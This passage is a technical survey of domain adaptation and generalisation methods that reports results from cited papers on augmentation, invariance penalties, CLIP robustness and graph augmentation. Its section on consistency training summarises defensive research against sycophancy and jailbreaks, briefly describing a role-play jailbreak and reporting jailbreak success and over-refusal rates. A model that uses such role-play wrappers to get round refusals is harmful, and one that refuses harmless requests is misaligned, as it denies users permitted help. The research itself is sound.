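Shen and colleagues estimated the overlaps on real data by training classifiers to distinguish augmented images from two groups, with higher error indicating more overlap. On DomainNet, the classifiers confused images of the same class from different domains 27.4% of the time, and images that differed in both class and domain 25.1% of the time. On Living-17, a dataset built from ImageNet, the figures were 36.6% and 19.6%. The condition held on both datasets, but narrowly on DomainNet.

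They then repeated the test on learned representations. Within a class, a classifier confused the domains 7.5% of the time on DomainNet after contrastive pre-training with SwAV, and 13.6% after DANN. On Living-17 the errors were 12.7% and 18.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so both representations reveal the domain, SwAV's more clearly, and DANN falls well short of its goal of hiding it.

The next table gives target accuracy in per cent. For the first three methods it shows the better result of two augmentation settings.

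| Method | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| DANN | 45.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| SENTRY (self-training) | 31.6 | 75.5 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 44.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 75.4 |
| The same, with unlabelled images from more domains | 51.7 | 82.0 | 65.9 | – |

Contrastive pre-training is within a point of the best comparison method on two datasets and ahead on the other two, although an older method, Dirt-T, had already reached 75.3% on the last task. The domain information evidently did little harm on these datasets.

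Two further experiments support the overlap explanation. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ accounted for 78% of the variation in target accuracy, measured relative to the worst source domain for each target. The fitted exponents were 14.9 for $\alpha/\gamma$ and 2.7 for $\beta/\gamma$, so the link between domains mattered far more than the link between classes. Shen and colleagues then pre-trained on only the Living-17 images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removes the images that connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

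Their direct evidence that class and domain occupy separate directions is weaker. The weights of class and domain classifiers had an average cosine similarity below 0.02, but two random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. Classifiers for the same class, trained separately on the two domains, would have a similarity of 1 in the four-image example, but they had a similarity of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet.

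### Correcting the boundary with self-training

Unlabelled target images can help to move a source boundary that is slightly wrong for the target. In self-training, a classifier labels the target images itself and then trains on those labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) combined self-training with contrastive pre-training on eight benchmarks in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*.

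| Target accuracy (%) | ERM | Self-training | Contrastive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 48.9 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 |
| Visda alone | 20.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Average of the other seven | 52.9 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 67.2 |

Much of contrastive pre-training's advantage over self-training comes from Visda, but the gain from combining the two methods doesn't, and the combination was best on all eight benchmarks. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pre-training raised average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%. All the networks started from random weights, which helps explain why even the combined method reached only 27.1% on Office-Home.

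Garg and colleagues explain the difference with a small model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and a stable feature equals $0.5y$ in both domains. Twenty spurious features equal $y$ exactly in the source but are independent noise with variance 1 in the target. ERM weights the stable feature by 0.5 and each spurious feature by 1. On a target example, the stable feature contributes $0.25y$ to the score and the spurious features contribute noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, so the target accuracy is 52%.

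Self-training from that classifier fails because its labels for the target mostly follow the noise, and training on them strengthens the mistake. Contrastive pre-training, with an augmentation that randomly rescales every feature, produces a representation that gives more weight to the stable feature but keeps some of the spurious ones. A classifier on this representation is still imperfect, but it labels enough target examples correctly for self-training to correct the rest, and the combination reaches nearly perfect accuracy.

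Their measurements on real images fit this account. They froze each network and trained linear classifiers on labelled target data to find the best accuracy the representation allows. Contrastive pre-training raised this best accuracy by about 14 points. Classifiers trained on source labels stayed well below it, and self-training narrowed the gap without raising the best accuracy much. So the boundary that Shen and colleagues derive for both domains is only approximately right in practice.

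### Why the target images matter

All of these gains depend on using unlabelled target images in both contrastive pre-training and self-training. When Garg and colleagues left those images out of contrastive pre-training and used them only for self-training, average accuracy was about five points below the full combination, similar to that of contrastive pre-training alone.

The theory has the same dependence. If the four-image example contained only the two sketches during pre-training, the loss would not determine how the photos are represented. Someone training for an unseen domain also can't estimate $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for it. They can only measure connectivity among the training domains, as Wei and colleagues did, and hope that the new domain behaves similarly. The finding that domain information can be harmless therefore doesn't show that it is safe to keep in domain generalisation.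 Even with target images, the method can do poorly, as Shen and colleagues note for iWildCam.

### When a penalty removes too much

Removing everything that varies between environments can also lower accuracy. Suppose a stable feature of a scan gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time. A mark from the scanner agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time in one hospital and 10% in another, and the two cues are independent given the diagnosis. A rule that uses only the stable feature is 80% accurate in both hospitals. The best rule follows the mark in the first hospital and reverses it in the second, which gives 90% accuracy in each, but the first hospital's rule is only 10% accurate in the second.

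*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a general version of the first half of this example. Under its assumptions, the best predictor that uses both kinds of feature has lower risk in every environment than the best predictor that uses only the stable kind. But the best predictor can differ between environments, and finding it for a new hospital requires data from that hospital or an assumption about it.

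An invariance penalty can also make a model ignore stable features. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-invariance and defines it as keeping only some of the stable features, which predict the label as well as the full set does in training but not in the test data. For example, if every toxic training molecule had both a nitro group and a second toxic group, a model could rely on the nitro group alone and miss new molecules that contained only the second group.

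Wang and colleagues generated data with eight stable and eight spurious features. Each stable feature had a mean of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 5. They trained small networks with two invariance penalties, IRMv1 and VREx. They measured how strongly a network responded to a group of features by setting all the other inputs to zero and taking the length of the representation. The networks responded much less to some groups of stable features than to others.

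This shows an imbalance, but not that the imbalance is harmful. Even the noisiest stable feature alone gives 98% accuracy in these data, and the cleanest ones are nearly perfect, so a network could ignore most of them without losing accuracy. Showing that the penalty caused the imbalance would also require the same measurement on networks trained without the penalty.

Their experiment on coloured digits is more informative. Colour predicts the label in training but misleads in one test set, and a second test set is grey. The remedy, DivIL, adds an ordinary contrastive loss to the invariance penalty and sets a share of the features to zero when computing it. The contrastive loss rewards features that distinguish examples, so it counteracts a penalty that discards them. The printed formula for the contrastive loss uses squared distance where it should use similarity, which would push the two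 views apart.

| Method | Misleading colours | With DivIL | Grey digits | With DivIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.18 | – | 70.74 | – |
| IRM | 65.30 | 66.40 | 66.66 | 66.97 |
| VREx | 67.05 | 67.50 | 68.96 | 69.30 |
| Fishr | 69.18 | 69.25 | 70.35 | 70.43 |

On grey digits, where colour can't help or mislead the network, IRM scores 4 points below ERM. This suggests that IRM's penalty made the network lose some information about shape. DivIL recovers only 0.3 points of this gap, and all of its gains in the table are smaller than the variation between runs.

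Gains elsewhere are larger but uneven. On six molecular datasets, adding DivIL to the graph method CIGA raised the average score by 1.1 points. In a language task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the less familiar of two new test sets was 55.5% for IRM and 59.2% for DivIL, though Wang and colleagues report the best of several weightings for this task. DivIL could also restore spurious features along with stable ones if the augmentation leaves the spurious ones intact.

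In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of CORAL, a penalty on differences between the feature distributions of the training domains. They used rotated and coloured digits, and colour carried no information about the label in the test domain.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy, 3 domains | Accuracy, 9 domains | Accuracy, 17 domains |
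|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| 100 | 50.8 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| 500 | 50.8 | 64.9 | 59.8 |

With three domains, every version performed at chance because the data had too little evidence to separate shape from colour. Adding domains helped at first, but then accuracy fell, and it fell much more steeply under the strong penalty. The total training budget was fixed, so each domain got a smaller share as the number grew. That could explain some of the decline at every penalty weight, but not why the strong penalty did so much worse with the same 17 domains.

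Nguyen and colleagues also prove that requiring a representation to be exactly invariant given the label across more domains can't increase its information about the label. The information lost may be spurious, so the theorem alone does not imply lower accuracy on new data. Their alternative divides the network into experts and aligns two domains only where both use the same expert. It reached 73.5% with 17 domains. Removing the alignment loss lowered its accuracy on PACS from 90.9% to 86.9%, so selective alignment was still useful. None of these methods used target data for training, so this evidence is more relevant to domain generalisation than the results of Shen and colleagues.

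### Captions or training images?

CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with captions. An image's positive is its own caption, and its negatives are the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, the model compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". These models do unusually well on sketches and other renditions, and researchers disagree about whether this is due to the captions or the training images.

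Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue for the captions. In their model an animal feature $z_1$ equals the label plus noise, and a background feature $z_2$ usually matches the label in training. After training, the similarity between an image and a text depends on how strongly their features vary together in the training pairs. A text that mentions only the animal gives the score

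$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_1 + (2p-1)\,z_2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $p$ is how often the background matches the label. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.95$ this is $2z_1 + 0.9z_2$. The best predictor for the training labels is $2z_1 + 2.9z_2$, which leans more heavily on the background. If the background becomes random and its own variation is negligible, the text-based classifier is right 82% of the time and the label-based one 66%.

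The advantage arises because animals vary more than grass does and because the captions omit the background. Captions can also help the model apply details learned from one class to another. If a picture shows a wolf beside a leafless tree and the caption mentions the tree, the model learns that trees need not have green leaves. Xue and colleagues prove that captions containing only class labels do not improve robustness.

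They also cite an experimental study by Fang and colleagues, which attributed CLIP's robustness to its diverse images and found that captions contributed little. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, obtained similar results by training CLIP and DINO, which uses no text, on the same 10 million images. Accuracy on a newly collected ImageNet test set was 53.0% for CLIP and 53.5% for DINO. Captions mainly helped with fine distinctions, such as between car models (74.7% for CLIP and 54.1% for DINO). But Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled images for both models, and the analysis by Xue and colleagues predicts that this removes the benefit of captions. The two robustness tests Liu and colleagues used also contain ordinary photographs and no sketches or paintings.

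Another possibility is that CLIP was trained on images like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing every training image that was closer to a test sketch than the nearest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on sketches. Close resemblance to the test images therefore explains only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

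The remaining data still contained many other sketches, however. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, cite later work in which removing all non-photographic images brought CLIP down to roughly the level of ImageNet-trained models. In their own experiments they controlled which domains and classes each CLIP model saw:

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes (%) |
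|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Other domains, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other domains, and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9 |
| Other domains, and sketches including the test classes | 44.3 |

Training on diverse domains helps even without sketches, but including sketches helps more. Supervised classifiers also improved with more diverse domains, but CLIP still did better, so the captions may also contribute. Large web datasets contain images from most of the usual test domains, so CLIP's scores on those domains are weaker evidence of how it handles unseen domains than the result in the second row.

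Kempf and colleagues also found a case where making the domains' representations more alike did not help. Their models recognised 50.7% of quick line drawings from classes they had seen in that style, but only 1.7% from other classes. The drawings formed a separate cluster in the representation, apparently because some captions named the style. Training with captions that never mentioned style brought the drawings closer to the other domains, yet accuracy on classes not seen as drawings was 0.7%. The network still processed the drawings differently in its earlier layers. It had learned to place drawings of familiar classes near the right photographs without learning features that would carry over to drawings of other classes.

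## Which features can an augmentation change without doing harm?

An augmentation can safely change a feature that carries no information about the label in new environments. But a feature that varies between environments can still carry such information. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) shows this with photographs from camera traps. The background differs from camera to camera, but it also shows whether the camera stands in a savanna or a rainforest. That helps to identify the animal, since African elephants, for example, don't live wild in Guatemala. Replacing the background would remove this information.

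### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they vary with the domain and whether they help to predict the label:

| | Similar in every domain | Varies with the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | Object features (the animal's shape) | Robust domain features (habitat) |
| Doesn't help | Noise (which way the animal faces) | Spurious domain features (the number of trees) |

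The rows refer to the whole population of domains, of which the training domains are a sample. Across all possible cameras, the number of trees in view is unrelated to the species. But in a sample of three cameras, the only one facing two trees might have taken all the zebra photos, and a network could then learn to use the number of trees to predict the species.

Habitat varies with the environment, but its relation to the species is roughly the same everywhere, so it doesn't fit the simpler division into stable and environment features. It helps a classifier only on average, since it would mislead one at a zoo. Gao and colleagues accept this because they aim for a low average error over new domains, not for a classifier that is optimal in every one.

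Three kinds of augmentation differ in the features they change. Generic augmentation, such as flipping an image, changes only noise. Domain-invariant augmentation changes everything that varies with the domain, including habitat. Targeted augmentation changes the spurious domain features and leaves the robust ones unchanged.

### What each augmentation costs in a linear model

In their model, each domain has a list of fixed attributes, some robust and some spurious, drawn independently with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The learner sees each attribute only through noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label is

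$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{rob}}^\top \mu_{\text{rob}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ holds the object features, $\mu_{\text{rob}}$ the domain's robust attributes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The learner fits a linear predictor by least squares, with unlimited examples from each of $D$ training domains. Its excess error is its expected squared error over all domains minus that of the best linear predictor. With $p$ domain features in total, $q$ of them robust, $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ and $V = \tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{rob}}\|^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, the results are:

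| Augmentation | Excess error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | At least $V(1 - D/p)$ | $D < p$ |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly $V$ | None |
| Targeted | At most $V\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(q+2)\log(4Dq)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ | $\gamma^2 > 1$ and $D > \frac{2(q+2)\log(4Dq)}{(1-r)^2}$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1 |

For example, their simulations use 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With those settings, 200 training domains and $\tau^2\|\beta_{\text{rob}}\|^2$ set to 1, the excess error is 0.91 with domain-invariant augmentation, at least 0.55 without augmentation and at most 0.05 with targeted augmentation.

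Without augmentation, the learner must estimate 505 weights from 200 lists of attributes, one for each training domain. The training domains don't differ in 305 directions, so the learner can't estimate the weights along them. More photographs from the same cameras would not help. Targeted augmentation leaves only 5 domain features, and 200 domains are enough to learn their weights well. Domain-invariant augmentation replaces the robust features with random values, so the learner gives them no weight however many domains it has.

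With unlimited data per domain and $\gamma^2 > 1$, domain-invariant augmentation never beats using none. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, however, it beat both generic and no augmentation when there were few domains. Generic augmentation also reduced the error, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples.

The guarantee for targeted augmentation requires at least 29 training domains even with a single robust feature. Two of the three real datasets that Gao and colleagues use have far fewer, so the theory motivates those experiments but doesn't predict their results.

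### Animals, tumours and bird calls

For each dataset they designed an augmentation by hand:

- **Camera traps (iWildCam).** The program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from a training camera that has also recorded that species.
- **Tumour slides (Camelyon17).** The program randomly varies the colours of the two stains, haematoxylin and eosin, and leaves the shapes of the cells alone. Hospitals differ in staining, which is spurious, but also in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which is related to what the tumours look like.
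- **Bird calls.** The program pastes a call onto a recording from the same region and varies the volume settings. The microphone's noise is spurious, while the insects in the background indicate the habitat.

The table compares scores on new domains with those of the best alternative. The alternatives included generic augmentations and methods that encourage domain invariance, such as DANN and IRM.

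| Dataset | Training domains | Measure | Best alternative | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 243 cameras | F1 score | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tumour slides | 3 hospitals | Accuracy | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Bird calls | 9 microphones | F1 score | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The tumour result is the most impressive, but the size of the gain again depends on the baseline. It is 8.5 points instead of 15.2 when compared with the 82.0% that ERM reached with augmentation in the extended WILDS benchmark. Pre-training reduces it further. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, stain variation raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 97.1%. On camera traps, careful pasting still helped a strong model, raising its F1 score from 43.5 to 45.5.

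### An elephant in the rainforest

Suppose a night photograph shows only a blurred grey flank that could equally well belong to an elephant or a tapir. If the background is a Kenyan savanna, the animal is almost certainly an elephant. But if an augmentation pastes elephants and tapirs onto savanna and rainforest equally often, habitat no longer indicates species in the augmented data, and the best classifier for that data is right only half the time on photographs like this one. Losing this cue would hardly matter for sharp photographs, but camera traps take many pictures of blurred or half-hidden animals.

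To test whether habitat matters in practice, Gao and colleagues removed the restriction on where the program could paste:

| F1 score | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, no augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Pasted where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| Bird calls, no augmentation | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Pasted into any region | 76.0 | 33.7 |
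| Pasted into the same region | 75.6 | 37.8 |

Most of the gain comes from breaking the link between the label and the particular camera or microphone. Preserving habitat adds 1.8 points for camera traps and 4.1 for bird calls. For bird calls, the unrestricted version does as well as the habitat-preserving one on familiar microphones, so a test on those alone would not have shown the damage.

The restriction on pasting works less well for rare species. If only one training camera has recorded a species, the program can paste the animal only onto that camera's backgrounds, so a model can still identify the species from the background.

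These networks all learned from labels, but a careless choice of augmentation could do more harm in contrastive learning. If one view shows the elephant in a savanna and the other shows it in a rainforest, perfect alignment removes the habitat from the representation, and no later classifier can recover it. The augmentation would then cause the over-invariance that *DivIL* attributes to the penalty in the loss.

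### Mixing images without a hand-made rule

Targeted augmentation requires someone to know which features are spurious, such as stain colour, and which aren't, such as habitat, though on graphs some methods try to learn which parts to preserve. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same method for every dataset. This method, Frequency-Pixel Connect, mixes a labelled source image $x_1$ with an unlabelled target image $x_2$ and keeps the label of $x_1$.

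The recipe relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude $A$ gives the strength of each pattern and the phase gives its position. Outlines depend mainly on phase, while contrast and overall colour depend more on amplitude. The method mixes the amplitudes of the two images within a randomly chosen region of the spectrum,

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)A(x_1) + \lambda A(x_2),$$

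and combines the result with the phase of $x_1$ to make an image $\hat{x}_f$. Because this can leave artefacts, it then blends in ordinary pixels from both images:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda_2)\,\hat{x}_f + \lambda_2\left[(1-\lambda_1)x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2\right].$$

The network first trains contrastively on unlabelled images from both domains, then fine-tunes on the mixed images. It beat other general-purpose methods by 3.0 points on camera traps, 4.9 on tumour slides, 6.4 on bird calls and 9.1 on galaxy photographs from two telescopes. Wang and colleagues report that it also beat the hand-made augmentations.

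On camera traps, mixing raised the connection between images of one species from different domains ($\alpha$) from 0.007 to 0.212. The connection between images that differ in both species and domain ($\gamma$) rose only from 0.021 to 0.051. The condition $\alpha > \gamma$ from the theory of domain adaptation therefore holds only with mixing.

But the formulas do not distinguish habitat from the number of trees. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that the method preserves robust domain features and in another that it varies them. Its success may be due more to the target images, which supply backgrounds from the domain where the network will be used. Because it uses those images, it is a method for domain adaptation, not domain generalisation.

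### Generated images of a new style

Unlike the augmentations above, a generative model can turn a photograph into a sketch. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. To alter an existing photograph, the program adds noise to it, which the model then removes. The result stays close to the photograph if the program adds only a little noise, but can be almost anything the prompt describes if it adds a lot.

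Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, compared several such methods under the same conditions. In one experiment they took 20 photographs of each of the 345 classes in DomainNet and generated five images from each photograph, with prompts such as "a sketch image of a dog". The table shows the classifier's accuracy with and without images from Diff-Mix, which replaces the object in a photograph with one from another class but keeps the background.

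| Test images | Photographs only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24.5 | 49.7 |
| Clip art | 6.4 | 31.6 |
| Paintings | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Sketches | 2.3 | 24.9 |
| Infographics | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| Quick line drawings | 0.8 | 5.0 |

More training data explains part of the gain, since accuracy on photographs also doubled. But accuracy on sketches rose from a tenth of the accuracy on photographs to half of it, so the new styles probably helped too. The test domains, which Li and colleagues describe as completely unseen, were new to the classifier, but the prompts named them, and the generator had trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *Test-Time Modification* (2025) objects that this approach assumes the designer can list the future domains and describe them in words. A new hospital's scanner might have no verbal description that a generator could use.

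### When the generator changes the label

The generator also has to preserve whatever determines the label. Li and colleagues tested this on photographs of animals, plants and fungi labelled at several levels of detail. With 123 broad groups (orders) as the classes, Diff-Mix raised accuracy slightly, from 55.0% to 55.4%. With 810 species, it lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 37.0%, and the other three methods lowered it too. A generated beetle with the wrong details may no longer match its species label, even though it is still a beetle.

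Stronger alteration increases both the benefit and the risk. When an off-the-shelf generator altered pictures of everyday objects, accuracy was highest with the strongest alteration tested. For bird species, the weakest alteration worked best, because the generator couldn't redraw the species accurately enough. Fine-tuning the generator on a few birds of each species allowed much stronger alteration.

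Newer generators made this problem worse. A classifier trained on five real photographs per bird species had 52.2% accuracy. Adding images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised this to 60.4%, but using version 2.1 instead lowered it to 48.7%, and version 3.5 lowered it to 44.7%. The newer images looked sharper but often had the wrong feather colours or beak shape. On everyday objects, the three versions did about equally well.

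### The generator as an environment

Generated images also share features that come from the generator. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained classifiers only on generated images of 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on real photographs. They used thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025. When prompts contained only class names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to do worse, even though the images looked better and followed the prompts more closely. Object detection showed the same trend. Average precision was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022, and 3.1 with Qwen-Image from 2025.

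Adamkiewicz and colleagues trace the decline to two causes. First, the generated images covered only a small part of the variety in real photographs, although classifiers trained on real photographs recognised them easily. Detailed captions widened the range. Second, the generated images had poor texture and fine detail, which captions barely improved. To isolate one source of this second problem, the researchers passed real photographs through the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that compresses and reconstructs images, without generating anything. A classifier trained on the results lost 2.5 points of accuracy on real photographs, and 14 points when it could use only fine detail.

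The same flaws can matter when generated images are added to real ones, though using generated images alone is a harsher test. In *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added generated fog and rain to the training data of a detector that had otherwise seen only clear daytime scenes. The detector did not significantly improve in real fog and rain, and sometimes got worse. They suggest that it learned artefacts such as fog that thickens in physically impossible ways. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the generator had added a new spurious domain feature.

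A biased generator can still reduce bias if the designer controls what it produces. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trained generators on chest X-rays in which patients' sex was deliberately linked to pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It then generated an equal number of images with the link reversed. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women in the real images were ill, for instance, the generated images would have 20% and 80%, so half of each sex would be ill in the combined data. The classifier improved at every level of bias tested. However, a network that could tell real images from generated ones could still use sex to predict illness within each set.

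*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) comes closest to targeted augmentation. It learns separate word tokens for an object, for the companion that usually appears beside it, and for the background, then generates images of the object without the companion. An object detector removes any images in which the companion still appears. This check protects against leftover context but doesn't confirm that the object has kept the details its label depends on.

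### Text edits that change the label

In language tasks, researchers have tried the opposite, changing a stable feature on purpose. People edit a sentence just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both versions. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so the model should learn that only the edited words matter.

A small example shows the danger in that "only". It comes from *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk about the results of *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021). The original training data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). The edited versions are "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). The table shows the weight a simple word-counting classifier gives each word.

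| Training data | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The edits remove the accidental weights on "book" and "movie", but they also remove the weight on "good", because it now appears once with each label. Any stable feature that the edits leave unchanged looks the same as a spurious one.

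Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with equally strong stable and spurious features. Let $a$ be the share of the stable signal, measured by squared length, that the edits change. Solving their model gives an error of

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

with edits and $1/6$ without them. Edits that cover a fifth of the signal double the error, and edits help only if they cover more than half. (The printed threshold is about 0.77, which doesn't follow from the model with the stated settings.)

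Their experiments used natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained only on edits that inserted words had 79% accuracy on new examples with insertions, compared with 75% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On examples where the edit added or removed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55% and the other scored 69%. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, MNLI, even with the number of examples fixed. Still, RoBERTa, the stronger of two pre-trained models, scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on edited data and 73.8% after training on ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found that adding edited data had no advantage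 over adding a similar amount of ordinary data.

The edits even strengthened existing spurious correlations. The easiest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to insert "not". Among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, the share of contradictions rose from 52% in the original data to 66% in the edited data. Among examples whose hypothesis reused more than 90% of its words from the premise, the share in which the premise entailed the hypothesis rose from 66% to 77%. Models trained on the edited data then did worse on MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

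He distinguishes spurious features that are irrelevant from those that are necessary but not sufficient. A film's title in a review is irrelevant, so it can change without affecting whether the review is positive. The word "not" is necessary because it reverses the meaning of what follows, although it doesn't settle the label by itself. Removing it from the data or the representation would therefore not solve the problem. He reports that removing all trace of word overlap from a representation can also remove information the task needs.

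### The same answer with an irrelevant cue

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of agreeing views to language models. One view is a plain prompt, such as a multiple-choice question. The other adds a cue that should not affect the response, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. For harmful requests, the cue is a jailbreak, text designed to get round the model's refusal, for example by asking it to play a character who never refuses.

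They tried two versions. The first records the model's own response to the plain prompt and trains it to give that response when the cue is present. The second works on the model's internal activations $h$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{cue}}) - h_{\text{init},t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\|^2$$

over all layers $l$ and over the word positions $t$ at the end of the prompt where the two versions match. This is an alignment loss without negatives. It doesn't need a term against collapse, because the targets come from the model before training and stay fixed.

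| Result (%) | Before | Same response | Same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Resists the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy without a cue | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | |
| Resists the user's wrong answer | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Accuracy without a cue | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
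| Jailbreaks that succeed | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |

Training on responses nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks of Gemini on this test, but the model also refused a quarter more of the harmless requests. Those requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the increase would be smaller in ordinary use. The extra refusals suggest that the model learned to refuse partly because of the jailbreak wrapper. The training examples encouraged this, since they paired wrappers only with requests that the model should refuse.

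Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can make a model consistently wrong if its response to the plain prompt is bad, and that a model may learn to ignore too much. As with backgrounds in camera-trap images, someone has to decide which cues are irrelevant. For example, a model should ignore a user's guess when computing a sum, but not a user's mention of a drug allergy when answering a medical question.

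## How does adversarial augmentation create new environments for graphs?

Adversarial augmentation creates new environments by weakening the parts of training graphs whose removal most raises the model's loss. A model that still predicts the label from these altered graphs may also do so in unseen environments. But removing a stable feature, such as a toxic molecule's nitro group, also raises the loss, because a good model relies on that feature most. Sui and colleagues' Adversarial Invariant Augmentation (AIA) therefore trains a second network to protect the stable features. This network has no labels for which features are stable, so the method depends on how accurately the network identifies them.

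### Two requirements and a worst case

Sui and colleagues start from two requirements. The augmented graphs should have environments that the training graphs lack, which they express as a distance of 1 on their measure of covariate shift. The stable part of each graph should stay the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A_{\text{sta}} - \tilde{A}_{\text{sta}}\|_F^2 \to 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|X_{\text{sta}} - \tilde{X}_{\text{sta}}\|_F^2 \to 0.$$

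Here $A_{\text{sta}}$ holds the edges of the stable part, $X_{\text{sta}}$ holds its node features, and the tilde marks the augmented version. Both conditions are necessary, because a graph with all its edges removed would also be unlike anything in the training data.

To find new environments, AIA trains for the worst distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{\tilde{P}:\, D(\tilde{P},P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\left[\ell(f(g),y)\right],$$

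where $f$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ is its loss on a graph $g$ with label $y$. $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between graphs. The cost of changing $g$ into $\tilde{g}$ is the squared distance between their representations, $\|h(\tilde{g})-h(g)\|^2$.

A good value for $\rho$ is hard to find, so they replace the limit with a penalty of weight $\gamma$. The problem then becomes a separate search for each training graph:

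$$\tilde{g}^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{g}} \left\{\ell(f(\tilde{g}),y) - \gamma\,\|h(\tilde{g})-h(g)\|^2\right\}.$$

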